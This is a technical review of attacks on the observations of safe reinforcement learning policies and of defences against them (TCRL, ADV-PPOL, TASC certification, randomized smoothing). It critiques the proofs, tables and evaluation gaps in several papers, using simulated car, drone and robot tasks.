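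In practice the critic is a network that learns from the states the policy visits. An attack can push the policy into states that are rare in training, where the critic's predictions may be poor. The proof also assumes that the policy always takes the same action for a given observation, but the policies in the experiments sample actions from a normal distribution.

In their pseudocode, Xu and colleagues collect training episodes by running the policy in the task without an attacker. In the text, however, they say that they collect rewards and costs while the policy is under attack, and two further constraints in the method use those rewards. Only the pseudocode version would need no simulated attacker at all.

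### Maximum or minimum?

The operator takes a maximum over reachable actions, but the printed training target for the critic takes a minimum:

c + γ·min Q(s′, a′)

Xu and colleagues must have intended the maximum, because they describe the result as the highest possible cumulative cost and define V with a maximum. The minimum looks like it was left over from WocaR-RL, where the worst case is the lowest reward. In the appendix, Xu and colleagues also use a minimum in their proof, write the signal as a reward R, and follow the WocaR-RL proof line by line. The proof works equally well with a maximum, because the maxima of two functions, like their minima, can differ by no more than the largest gap between the functions. The three-page extended abstract from the AAMAS 2026 conference contains the same mismatch.

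Whether the code uses a maximum or the printed minimum would matter a great deal. For the vehicle with its target at 0.8, the reachable next positions run from 0.55 to 1.05 at every step. With a maximum and γ = 0.99, the critic predicts a violation on every future step, for a total discounted cost of 100, and the constraint forces the target down. With the printed minimum, the critic's estimate is based on an attacker who always chooses the safest observation after the current action. V would then be 1, the cost of a single violation, so a limit of 5 would not constrain the policy.

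### Time-linked perturbations

TCRL mainly addresses attacks whose perturbations depend on one another. An ordinary observation attacker may add 0.25 to a reading at one step and subtract 0.25 at the next, but real disturbances seldom jump like this. Xu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who hijacks a warehouse's indoor positioning signal and shifts a robot's apparent location a little further in the same direction at each step.

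Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, introduced the formal definition. If pₜ is the perturbation at step t, a time-linked attacker must satisfy two limits:

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ε̄

They usually set ε̄ to one fifth of ε. Two perturbations in the ball can differ by at most 2ε, so the second limit, ε̄, has no effect once it reaches 2ε.

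The most harmful attack on the vehicle is a constant shift of −0.25, which satisfies the link. With ε̄ = 0.05, the attacker needs five steps to build up the full shift. The vehicle moves to 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 and then 1.05, so the link delays the first violation by only four steps.

An ideal time-linked attacker can't do more damage than an ideal ordinary one, because it has fewer options. Trained attackers are not ideal, though, and having fewer options can make a good attack easier to find. Liang and colleagues (2023) attacked a WocaR-RL policy with several values of ε̄, which controls how tight the link is. The attack did well at 0.02 and weakened as they loosened the link, although the looser attackers could have used the same perturbations.

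Their own defense, GRAD, trains a growing collection of policies against a growing collection of simulated attackers. In their tests on five robots, WocaR-RL earned 5% to 26% less reward than GRAD under a variant of the attack that links each perturbation to the average of the previous ten. GRAD takes about 20 to 40 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

Xu and colleagues let the allowed change grow with the size of earlier perturbations:

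ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + α·‖pₜ₋₁‖, with α between 0 and 1.

This limit never shrinks, so it can soon stop constraining the attacker. Suppose ε is 0.25, ε̄ starts at 0.05, α is 0.1, and the attacker pushes in one direction as fast as it can. It reaches the full shift of 0.25 on step 4. By step 21 the allowed change exceeds 2ε, or 0.5, which is the largest possible difference between two shifts, so from then on the attacker is an ordinary one.

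TCRL's critic does not use the link between successive perturbations either. The set Ω contains every action the policy could take for any observation in the ball, whatever the previous perturbation was. The critic therefore treats time-linked attacks like any others and may overestimate the safety cost they can cause.

### Limits on the pattern of rewards

TCRL also has two constraints on rewards. Xu and colleagues argue that a time-linked attacker models the reward function from the policy's past rewards and uses that model to plan increasingly harmful perturbations. Less predictable rewards should make this harder.

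The first constraint limits the autocorrelation of rewards. It sets an upper threshold on the average absolute correlation between the reward at step t and the rewards at previous steps within a time window.

The second concerns entropy, a measure of how spread out the recent rewards are. The algorithm sorts the rewards in the window into N equal bins and computes

H = −Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of rewards in bin i. H may not change by more than a set amount from one step to the next.

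This second limit doesn't enforce unpredictability. If a car drives at a steady speed and all its rewards fall into one bin, H is zero at every step, and so is the change in H. The constraint is then satisfied even though the next reward is predictable.

Attackers also don't need the reward history. The time-linked attacker that Xu and colleagues built for their tests chooses the reachable action with the lowest

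Q_r(s, a) − λ·Q_c(s, a),

where λ is here a fixed weight below 1. It reads the critics directly and would work the same way if the rewards looked like noise, so the tests can't show whether unpredictable rewards hinder an attacker who has to learn from them.

Even an outsider can do without rewards, since the objective of the recording-based attack by Fan and colleagues contains no reward term.

### Results on four tasks

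Xu and colleagues trained TCRL on the Run and Circle tasks with a car and a simulated ball. Each cell shows the average reward, then the average cost, over 50 episodes and 10 random seeds.

| Task | No attack | MAD | Random | MC | Time-linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 669 / 0.00 | 596 / 0.00 | 550 / 0.00 | 754 / 15.56 | 709 / 3.84 |
| Ball-Run | 1,032 / 0.00 | 971 / 0.00 | 991 / 0.00 | 1,155 / 6.62 | 1,155 / 1.56 |
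| Car-Circle | 161 / 0.00 | 159 / 0.00 | 179 / 0.00 | 178 / 7.58 | 177 / 2.38 |
| Car-Run | 760 / 0.00 | 684 / 0.00 | 751 / 0.00 | 862 / 0.72 | 900 / 0.18 |

The first three columns show no violations, which is a good result because the undefended ball had substantial costs under MAD in both of its tasks. The average cost also stayed below 5 everywhere under the time-linked attack.

The MC attack was more damaging than the time-linked attack in all four tasks, although Xu and colleagues call the time-linked attack the worst case. Under MC, TCRL also had a higher cost than ADV-PPOL(MC) in every task, by about 0.3 in Car-Run and by 2 to 7 in the others.

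ADV-PPOL(MC) had the advantage of training against this attacker, and its cost in Ball-Circle varied so widely between episodes that the ranking is uncertain. But a worst-case constraint should hold against the MC attacker too. The constraint applies to discounted cost, so a raw total slightly above 5 need not break it. The 15.56 violations in Ball-Circle probably do break it, since their discounted total would be about 6.7 if they were spread evenly over 200 steps. If so, either the critic underestimated the worst case there or training failed to enforce the constraint.

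The main claim for TCRL is that it reduces safety cost under time-linked attacks by up to 190.77 times. This figure comes from Car-Run, where TCRL had a cost of 0.18 and a policy trained on random noise had a cost of 34.52. The difference, 34.34, is about 191 times TCRL's cost. In the same task, ADV-PPOL(MC) had a cost of 0.36. That cost and TCRL's are both far below the limit, and they differ by less than the standard deviation of either.

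The time-linked attacker tries to lower reward as well as raise cost. It lowered the reward of all three comparison policies in every task, but TCRL's reward rose by 6% to 18%. Xu and colleagues argue that a cautious policy gives up some reward in normal conditions and benefits from its caution under attack. That would explain a low cost, but not why an attack would increase reward. More likely, the attacker pushed TCRL's policies toward high-cost actions, which also tend to earn more reward in these tasks. The MC attack raised TCRL's rewards by similar amounts.

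The reward of 900 in Car-Run is still hard to explain, because a car that keeps to the speed limit should earn less than one that breaks it. It is the highest reward of any policy in that task under any condition, above the 882 earned by an undefended car with a cost of 282.

### Which parts of TCRL matter

Xu and colleagues also removed one part of TCRL at a time and repeated the time-linked attack. The cells again show reward, then cost.

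| Task | Full TCRL | Without worst-case cost | Without reward limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 709 / 3.84 | 699 / 17.54 | 588 / 0.00 |
| Ball-Run | 1,155 / 1.56 | 1,169 / 27.60 | 1,066 / 2.73 |
| Car-Circle | 177 / 2.38 | 164 / 4.75 | 126 / 2.46 |
| Car-Run | 900 / 0.18 | 862 / 20.52 | 745 / 0.00 |

The policy's safety comes from the worst-case cost critic. Without it, cost rises in every task and exceeds 5 in three. This also suggests that the code used a maximum, because a critic that estimated cost under the safest observations would probably not have made the policy more careful than an ordinary constraint does. The evidence is indirect, since Xu and colleagues do not say whether they kept an ordinary cost constraint when they removed the worst-case one.

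The reward limits do little for safety. Without them, cost falls to zero in two tasks, rises by about 1 in Ball-Run and barely changes in Car-Circle. Under attack, policies with the limits earn 8% to 41% more reward than those without. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the limits counter the attacker. But they do not report what policies without the limits earn when there is no attack, so the limits may raise reward with or without one.

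## Does safety under the strongest attacker guarantee safety under every other?

Liu and colleagues argue that a policy whose expected cost stays within the limit under the strongest possible maximum-cost (MC) attacker also stays within it under every attacker with the same perturbation radius. But ADV-PPOL trains against a weaker attacker than this argument requires, so a policy can stay within the limit under that attacker and still exceed it under another.

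### The attacker's own decision problem

Against a fixed policy, the attacker's choice of false observations is a decision process of its own, with the safety cost as the payoff. If the attacker shows s̃ in true state s, the probability of moving to s′ is

p̂(s′|s, s̃) = Σₐ π(a|s̃)·p(s′|s, a).

Let W(s) be the highest expected future cost that any attacker can cause from state s. It satisfies

W(s) = max over s̃ of Σₐ π(a|s̃) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a)·[c(s, a, s′) + γW(s′)].

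An attacker who always shows an observation that reaches this maximum causes the highest possible cost from every state. Randomizing would not help, because an average over several observations cannot exceed the value of the best one. Memory would not help either, because the true state already contains everything that affects the future. (This assumes that the policy has no memory. If it does, the attacker's state has to include what the policy remembers.)

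In a small enough environment, the optimal attack can be computed exactly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* gives the example of an agent on a grid that earns +1 at its goal and −1 at each trap. The agent follows a table of optimal actions, so it has no neural network errors to exploit. An optimal attacker who can shift the agent's observed position by one cell still repeatedly sends it into a trap.

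If the policy's expected cost is at most κ under the optimal MC attacker, no other attacker in the same ball can raise it above κ.

### What the maximum-reward version guarantees

Liu and colleagues make a parallel claim, with a weaker conclusion, for the maximum-reward (MR) attacker. It applies to a policy whose expected cost is within the limit under the optimal MR attacker.

1. The attacked policy is then a safe policy, so it earns no more than the best safe policy.
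2. No other attacker can raise the reward further than the optimal MR attacker does.
3. Under every attacker in the ball, the policy therefore earns no more than the best safe policy.

This rules out violations that come with an unusually high reward, but a policy can also violate the constraint while earning little. Suppose the vehicle on a line must stay between 0.6 and 1, and its target is 0.7. With a radius of 0.25 and a correction strength of 1, the MR attacker moves it up to 0.95, which is safe. An attacker that shifts the observation the other way moves it down to 0.45, where it earns less and violates the constraint at every step. A similar failure is possible in the Run tasks, where drifting sideways across a boundary brings the robot no closer to its target. In two of the Circle tasks, the MR-trained policies of Liu and colleagues exceeded the cost limit under the MC attacker.

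### The gap in the proof

Liu and colleagues define the MC attacker in two ways. The first is the optimal attacker described above, which maximizes the policy's total expected cost. The second is the practical attacker, which maximizes the unattacked policy's Q_c(s, a) and so chooses each false observation as if the attack ended after the current step.

The appendix proof starts from the second definition, but a few lines later it assumes that the attacker's choice maximizes immediate cost plus future cost under continued attack. This holds for the first definition but not the second, because the observation that does the most harm in a single attack need not be the best start to a long one. Starting from the first definition easily fixes the proof and makes the guarantee correct, but the guarantee then no longer applies to the attacker in the experiments.

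The smoother vehicle has a correction strength of 0.2 and a target of 0.8. One false observation moves it to 0.85 at most, and it then drifts back to its target without a violation. A perfect cost critic for the unattacked policy therefore predicts zero cost for every observation the attacker could show. With no gradient to follow, the practical MC attacker leaves the observation unchanged, and the measured cost is zero. Yet an attacker that lowers the observation by 0.25 at every step causes 193 violations in 200 steps. The practical MR attacker would find this attack because the reward rises with every small move upward.

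ADV-PPOL collects its data under attack, but this does not close the gap because its cost critic's training target uses the action the policy would take on the true next state s′. Drawing that action from π(·|ν(s′)) instead would make the critic predict the cost under continued attack by the current attacker. Liu and colleagues did not try this. Xu and colleagues designed their worst-case cost critic to estimate cost under continued attack.

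Even with the right critic, the practical attacker could miss the worst observation because of prediction errors or because its search stops at a local maximum. It can never do more damage than the optimal attacker, so the safety cost measured under it is a lower bound on the worst case, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. The recording-based attack of Fan and colleagues often beat both practical attackers, which is direct evidence that they fall short of the optimal one.

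### Training the attacker

A developer can get closer to the optimal attacker by training one with reinforcement learning. *Learned Optimal Adversary* did this for attacks on reward. A second network takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which the algorithm clips to the ε-ball. The policy under attack is part of the attacker's environment, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's reward. PPO improves the attacker over many episodes. Because the attacker's return includes the later effects of each false observation, it can learn to set up damage several steps ahead. It also needs no access to the policy's gradients or critics.

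The table compares this attacker with an older one that follows the gradient of a reward critic, much as MC follows the cost critic. The first three numeric columns give the average reward of an undefended policy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last two give the reward of defended policies under the most damaging of six types of attack.

| Robot | No attack | Critic attack | Trained attacker | Defended against critic attack | Defended against trained attacker |
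|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,464 | 636 | 291 | 976 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,424 | 1,086 | 733 | 2,213 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,761 | −660 | 447 | 2,170 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 4,934 | −872 | −672 | 33 |

The undefended Ant policy lost only 13% of its reward under the critic attack, but the trained attacker made it walk backwards. Training against the critic attack hardly helped, and in Hopper and Walker2d the defended policies performed worse in the worst case than the undefended ones.

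These experiments concern reward, but the same method would work for safety if the attacker were trained to maximize cost. Liu and colleagues did not test ADV-PPOL against such an attacker, and doing so would be a harder test than the ones they ran. Passing it would still not prove that the policy is safe under every attacker, because a trained attacker is only approximately optimal. The reported worst cases come from hundreds of attackers with different settings, and another setting might have done more damage.

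### What even a perfect guarantee leaves out

Even if a developer found the optimal MC attacker and the policy stayed within the limit against it, the result would hold only under the conditions in the proof.

A policy that is safe at one radius can become unsafe at a slightly larger one. The vehicle with a correction strength of 1 and a target of 0.75 is only just safe at a radius of 0.25. At a radius of 0.26, it settles at 1.01 and violates the constraint at every step.

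Other kinds of error may fall outside the ball. If the vehicle's position sensor freezes at 0.70, the vehicle keeps correcting upward by 0.05 per step. Starting from 0.75, it crosses the boundary on the sixth step, by which time the reading is off by 0.30. The guarantee doesn't cover this ordinary sensor fault because the error exceeds 0.25.

The guarantee also assumes that the environment behaves as it did when the developer found the attacker. A steady wind that pushes the vehicle up by 0.05 per step would make it settle at 1.05 under the same attack, even though the observations are no worse than before.

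Finally, the guarantee covers only the average over episodes, like the cost limit itself. Since costs are never negative, an average of 5 implies that at most 10% of episodes can have a cost of 50 or more, but it does not cap the cost of any single episode.

Teams of robots need a separate guarantee because actions that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. For example, two robots that face each other may be safe if either one moves forward but collide if both do. An attacker who chooses each robot's false observation separately can miss such combinations. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) therefore choose target actions jointly for all the attacked robots and account for evasive moves by the others. Their attack caused more safety cost than existing observation attacks while largely preserving the team's reward.

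### Certifying that no unsafe state is reachable

Certification calculates a limit on what any attack of a given size could do, instead of searching for a harmful attack. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) presented the first such method aimed at safety rather than reward. Its algorithm, TASC, finds a perturbation radius at which no attack can bring the system into an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.

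TASC needs a finite set of actions, a known starting state, and a deterministic simulator. It builds a tree of every sequence of actions that an attacker could make the policy take. Suppose the vehicle starts at 0.8 and at each step can stay or move 0.1 up or down. Its policy moves up if the observed position is below 0.75, moves down if it is above 0.85, and otherwise stays. Positions above 1 are unsafe, and the horizon is three steps. TASC tries the radii 0, 0.04, 0.08 and so on.

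1. At radius 0 the vehicle stays at 0.8 throughout, which is safe. If this path were unsafe, TASC would stop and return zero.
2. At 0.04 the observation at 0.8 lies between 0.76 and 0.84. The only possible action is still to stay, so there are no new paths to check.
3. At 0.08 the observation can be as low as 0.72 or as high as 0.88, so all three actions are possible. TASC adds the new branches and finds that the vehicle can reach 0.9. There the lowest possible observation is 0.82, so it cannot climb further.
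4. At 0.16 the vehicle at 0.9 may observe 0.74 and climb to 1.0, which is still allowed.
5. At 0.28 the vehicle at 1.0 may observe 0.72 and climb to 1.1. This is unsafe, so TASC stops and returns 0.24, the last radius that passed.

The exact answer is 0.25, and the difference is smaller than the 0.04 between successive radii. The horizon also matters. If it were two steps, every radius would pass, because the vehicle cannot reach 1.1 that quickly.

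For a neural network, TASC cannot list the possible actions exactly. The policies of Wu and colleagues use one network to predict the positions of nearby vehicles from an image and another to assign a value to each action. TASC first bounds the predicted positions over all allowed changes to the image. Then it bounds each action's value over all positions within those bounds. It can rule out an action whose highest possible value is below another action's lowest. Loose bounds may leave some impossible actions in the tree, which lowers the certified radius but never makes it wrong.

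Wu and colleagues tested TASC in three simulated driving scenarios, with horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps. They counted a state as unsafe if the car had collided or was within one unit of distance of another vehicle. TASC explored less than 5% of the full tree at 5 steps, less than 0.01% at 10 and less than 0.001% at 15. The last two figures are weaker evidence of efficiency than they appear, because the search was capped at 500 nodes. If the car has five actions, as in the standard version of this simulator, the full tree for 10 steps has about 12 million nodes, so 500 nodes are only 0.004% of it. The search reached the cap in only a few cases, which is better evidence of efficiency.

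Neither ordinary training nor adversarial training with a gradient attack produced policies with a useful certified radius. Training on calculated bounds, both for the whole policy and for the network that predicts positions, gave the best balance of reward and certified safety. A policy without a certificate may still be safe, since the bounds could be too loose, but the result shows that training against a gradient attack does not by itself make safety easy to prove.

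TASC certifies that a policy reaches no unsafe states, which is stricter than certifying a limit on cumulative cost. In these tests, however, the certificate covers at most 15 steps from a single starting state. Adding up the cost along each path in the tree would give an upper limit on cumulative cost, though Wu and colleagues did not do this. The method would also need major changes for the Run and Circle tasks. Their episodes last 100 to 300 steps, and the robots choose from a continuous range of actions, so there is no finite tree to search.

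### Certifying the total over an episode

Another family of certificates covers whole episodes by adding random noise to the policy's observations. An attack then only shifts the center of the noise. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the observations look similar with and without the attack, so the average result of an episode cannot change much.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended this approach to policies that should avoid bad episodes as well as do well on average. They score a policy by

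(1/β)·log E[exp(β·total reward)], with β below zero,

which is approximately the average reward plus β/2 times its variance. At β = −0.2, for example, a variance of 10 lowers the score by about 1. Their certificate is a lower bound on this score under attack. It partly addresses the problem of averages, because a policy with occasional disasters has a high variance.

For noise with standard deviation σ and an attack of total size ε, the total variation distance between the normal and the attacked observations is at most

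2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In their Lunar Lander task, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad, σ is 0.05. An attack of size 0.05 gives a distance of at most 0.38, and one of size 0.2 gives 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. The algorithm then looks for the lowest score that any distribution of episodes within this distance could have. It estimates the answer from simulated episodes, so the bound holds with 99% confidence rather than certainty.

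The size ε is a budget for the whole episode, whereas an MC attacker can use its full radius at every step. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024), which certifies reward in a similar way, converts a per-step radius into an episode budget by multiplying it by √H, where H is the number of steps. An attacker who shifts a single number by 0.05 in each of 200 steps therefore needs a budget of 0.71. With σ at 0.05, the distance is then almost 1, and the certificate gives no useful guarantee. Much stronger noise would reduce the distance, but the policy would have to act on much worse observations even when nobody attacks it.

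Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Kumar, Levine and Feizi had already proved that, with this kind of noise, the worst-case attacker uses the entire budget on the first step, so the assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. However, Li and colleagues adopt it without proving it for every norm their method allows.

In their experiments, training a policy to avoid risk usually raised its certified score, but only up to a point. In Lunar Lander, the bounds improved as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The reason may be the same as in a simpler task, deciding when to repair a machine that wears out. Risk-averse policies repair the machine earlier, so a false reading is less likely to change the decision. Too much caution leads to needless repairs, which lower the score with or without an attack.

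These certificates do not cover a cumulative cost limit either. They give a lower bound on a single reward signal, as do *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), on which Li and colleagues build, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025). The machine task comes closest, because its reward is the negative of the money spent on repairs, so a lower bound on reward limits that spending. But the policy is trying to minimize the spending, with no separate limit on it. A developer could bound the safety cost by using its negative as the reward in the version without risk aversion. A certified lower bound of −5 would then mean an expected cost of at most 5 for the policy with noise added, under any attack within the episode's budget.

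## Do violations fall under attacks absent from training?

Violations usually fall, but often not far enough to meet the cost limit. Liu and colleagues tested each adversarially trained policy against whichever attacker, maximum-cost (MC) or maximum-reward (MR), was absent from its training. At the same perturbation radius, the average cost was below the undefended policy's in all twelve cases, but above the limit of 5 in seven. Some of the same policies did much worse when Fan and colleagues attacked them with a different method and a larger radius.

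### Four kinds of unseen attack

An attack can differ from the training attack in its objective, its radius, how its perturbations change from one step to the next, or what the attacker knows. Researchers have tested adversarially trained policies against all four kinds of difference, but not equally well.

| What is new | Example | Tests on adversarially trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | an MR attack on an MC-trained policy | six tasks |
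| Radius | ε = 0.10 after training at 0.05 | three tasks, always with a new kind of attack as well |
| Link between steps | perturbations that may change only gradually | four tasks, always with a new objective as well |
| Knowledge | no access to the policy's gradients or critics | three tasks |

Only the change of objective has been tested with everything else held fixed. Liu and colleagues also varied the radius, but only against undefended policies. This gap matters because a safety margin just large enough for one radius can fail completely at a slightly larger one.

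### Swapping the MC and MR attackers

The table shows the average cost per episode when Liu and colleagues swapped the two attackers, alongside the cost of undefended policies under the same attack.

| Task | MR attack: undefended | MR attack: MC-trained | MC attack: undefended | MC attack: MR-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184.1 | 0.02 | 184.0 | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 78.8 | 13.48 | 79.0 | 3.58 |
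| Ant-Run | 120.7 | 5.3 | 65.6 | 0.96 |
| Car-Circle | 89.2 | 8.99 | 38.6 | 2.21 |
| Drone-Circle | 20.0 | 11.16 | 24.1 | 6.77 |
| Ant-Circle | 80.6 | 9.0 | 67.4 | 5.72 |

Adversarial training reduced the safety cost by a factor of at least 5 in every environment except Drone-Circle. The smaller reductions in Drone-Circle may understate the benefit, because the undefended drone probably crashes early under these attacks.

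MC-trained policies exceed the limit in five of the six tasks, and MR-trained policies in two. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the theory, since safety under an optimal MC attacker implies safety under every attacker in the ball, while safety under an optimal MR attacker guarantees less. In Ant-Run, the MR-trained ant had a lower cost under the MC attack than the MC-trained ant (0.96 against 2.21).

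This may be because the practical MC attacker's search sometimes has no gradient to follow, while the MR attacker's search nearly always has one. An MR-trained policy therefore probably meets a strong attack more often. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A policy can also adapt to one attacker. In Drone-Circle, the MC-trained drone earned a reward of 394 under the MC attack, compared with 310 without an attack and 251 under the MR attack. Its safety cost was 0.88 under MC and 11.16 under MR. It seems to have learned to fly with the false readings that the MC attacker typically supplies. The rewards vary a lot between episodes, so this is only suggestive.

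The costs also vary a lot. For the MC-trained drone in Drone-Circle, the MR attack produced an average cost of 11.16 with a standard deviation of 22.11. Each average covers 250 episodes, but these come from only five trained policies, and the published figures don't separate variation between policies from variation between episodes. If all the variation is between episodes, the standard error of that average is about 1.4. If it is all between policies, the standard error is about 10, and a training method that meets the limit could easily produce this average.

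Under the first assumption, five of the seven averages above the limit of 5 are clearly above it, and the other two (5.3 and 5.72) are too close to it to tell. Under the second, none of the seven is clearly above it. Some averages below the limit are also uncertain, such as the MR-trained drone's 3.58 in Drone-Run, which has a standard deviation of 7.44. The large cost reductions relative to undefended policies are much more certain than whether each policy meets the limit.

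### Other attackers at the same radius

Liu and colleagues also tested these policies against random noise, the maximum action difference (MAD) attacker and Adaptive MAD, none of which were used in training. The next table gives the highest average cost that any of the five attackers caused, including the training attacker.

| Task | MC-trained | Worst attacker | MR-trained | Worst attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
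| Car-Run | 0.02 | MR | 0.04 | MR |
| Drone-Run | 13.48 | MR | 6.62 | MR |
| Ant-Run | 5.3 | MR | 1.56 | MR |
| Car-Circle | 8.99 | MR | 2.21 | MC |
| Drone-Circle | 11.16 | MR | 12.33 | MAD |
| Ant-Circle | 9.0 | MR | 5.72 | MC |

Only four of the twelve combinations of task and training method stay within the limit under all five attackers, and three of those four used MR training.

Liu and colleagues instead summarize each policy by its average cost over the attackers, and none of these averages exceeds 3.99. They describe them as averages over five attackers, but the numbers match an average over six conditions, one of which is no attack. Such an average is suitable for comparing training methods but is a poor measure of safety, because an attacker would choose the most effective attack, and a cost of zero under random noise does not offset a cost of 11.16 under MR.

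In Drone-Circle, MAD raised the MC-trained drone's cost to 7.64 and the MR-trained drone's to 12.33, even though it ignores cost. Both drones had lower costs under the attackers they were trained against. Training still helped, since the undefended drone's cost under MAD was 42. Drones are hard to keep stable, and a large change in any direction may be enough to throw one off course. Adaptive MAD left both drones within the limit, at 4.25 and 0.4.

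Weaker attacks caused few problems. Neither random noise nor the minimum-reward attacker, which Liu and colleagues ran in four tasks, ever raised the average cost above 1.4.

The mixed attackers also caused very little cost in the two Car tasks:

| Task | Training | MC:MR = 3:1 | 1:1 | 1:3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | MC | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Car-Run | MR | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Car-Circle | MC | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
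| Car-Circle | MR | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The mixed-attack results for MC training on Car-Circle are hard to reconcile with the pure-attack results. MC-trained policies had a cost of 8.99 under the pure MR attack, but only 0.77 when MR made up three quarters of the attack's objective. Liu and colleagues do not explain the drop. The two objectives may conflict during the search, which would make the mixture a weak attack on a defended car. The car tasks are also the easiest, and nobody has published mixed-attack results for defended drones or ants.

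Adversarially trained FOCOPS policies had a safety cost below 2 under the swapped attackers in both Car tasks, and at most 0.04 under MAD. In Car-Circle, MAD had raised the undefended FOCOPS policy's cost to 19.9.

Training on random noise protected much less reliably against MAD. In Car-Circle, the noise-trained car had a safety cost of 103.5 under MAD, compared with 4.9 for the undefended car. The undefended car lost 59% of its reward and could hardly do the task, while the noise-trained car lost only 21% and kept driving, mostly outside the safe zone. A defense can therefore increase violations if it preserves performance but not safety.

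### Perturbations linked over time

Xu and colleagues attacked ADV-PPOL(MC) policies with the time-linked attacker they built to test TCRL. The table gives average costs over 50 episodes and 10 random seeds, again with a limit of 5.

| Task | Undefended, time-linked attack | MC-trained, MC attack | MC-trained, time-linked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.44 | 8.58 | 25.32 |
| Ball-Run | 241.54 | 4.58 | 29.32 |
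| Car-Circle | 2.72 | 2.74 | 2.80 |
| Car-Run | 30.78 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

In the two Ball tasks, adversarial training reduced the cost to about a third of the undefended level in one and an eighth in the other, but left it at five to six times the limit of 5. Although the standard deviations are large (28 and 20), with ten seeds both averages are more than two standard errors above the limit, even if all the variation is between policies. These two failures are therefore better established than any of the seven in the swapped-attacker tests.

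In Car-Run, the defense held. Car-Circle says little either way, because the attack hardly affected the undefended car.

The higher costs more likely came from the worst-case cost network that Xu and colleagues used to build the attacker than from the link itself, because that network accounts for a continuing attack and the MC attacker's critic does not. The link only takes options away from the attacker, so it probably did not cause the increase.

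The time-linked attacker may also have had an unfair advantage. The bounds that Xu and colleagues place on the policy's reachable actions can be too wide. If the attacker could pick any action within those bounds, it sometimes forced actions that no permitted observation would have caused. They do not say whether they checked for this. A cleaner experiment would run the same attacker on the same defended policy with and without the time link, but nobody has published one.

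### A larger radius and no access to the policy

Fan and colleagues' recording-based attack works without the policy's gradients or critics. Their paper also appeared under the title *Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

Some of its targets had been adversarially trained. Fan and colleagues attacked the defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released for three tasks, and reported the costs at a radius of 0.10, which is twice the training radius in Car-Circle and four times that in the two drone tasks. SA-PPOL(MAD) is the standard version of the SA-PPOL smoothing defense.

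| Policy | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| ADV-PPOL(MC) | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| ADV-PPOL(MR) | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Noise-trained | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| SA-PPOL(MAD) | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| SA-PPOL(MC) | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| SA-PPOL(MR) | 31.3 | 13.8 | left out, as it barely moves |

In Car-Circle, adversarial training reduced the cost by about a third, to 13 times the limit, which was little better than training on noise. In Drone-Circle, MC training made no difference. Yet the same defenses worked well against random perturbations of the same size. In Car-Circle, the cost under these perturbations was 48 for the undefended car and between 0.1 and 15 for cars trained on attacks or noise. The larger radius alone therefore does not explain the failures, because the policies could cope with larger errors when these were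 random.

Comparing the adversarially trained drones with the undefended one in Drone-Run is misleading. The trained drones had higher costs, but the attack worked badly on the undefended drone at this radius and caused less cost than random perturbations did. In a separate test, uniform random noise gave the undefended drone a cost of about 129. Fan and colleagues also ran episodes of up to 300 steps, three times as long as the Drone-Run episodes used in training, so a limit of 5 per 100 steps would correspond to 15. The defended drones' costs of 108 and 210 are far above even that limit, so these drones were clearly unsafe, even if training did not make them worse.

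The SA-PPOL policies look much safer here than in the tests by Liu and colleagues, and SA-PPOL(MC) looks almost perfect in Car-Circle. But in those earlier tests, SA-PPOL(MC) had an average cost of 91 in Car-Circle under the MC attack, at half the radius. The standard deviation was only 17, too small for any of the five trained cars to have been nearly free of violations. If the released car is one of those five, its cost of 0.8 here reflects a failure of the recording-based attack. When Fan and colleagues gave their attack the policy's own gradients, the cost rose only to 7.5, so better access alone was not enough to expose the violations that the MC attack had caused.

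Each cost in the table comes from a single trained policy and 50 episodes, so differences of a few points between defenses may be due to chance in training. Chance is less likely to explain the larger pattern, in which adversarially trained policies exceed the limit by a wide margin in all three tasks. But the test changed both the radius and the kind of attack, and Fan and colleagues do not publish the individual costs at the training radius, so how much each change contributed to the violations is unknown.

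Keeping recordings of a defended policy secret would not stop this attacker. Fan and colleagues repeated the attack on the defended policies using recordings of undefended ones, and it caused more cost than random perturbations did in 40 of 54 combinations of policy and radius. Against three of the nine policies trained on attacks or noise, recordings of undefended policies worked better at every radius than recordings of the target itself.

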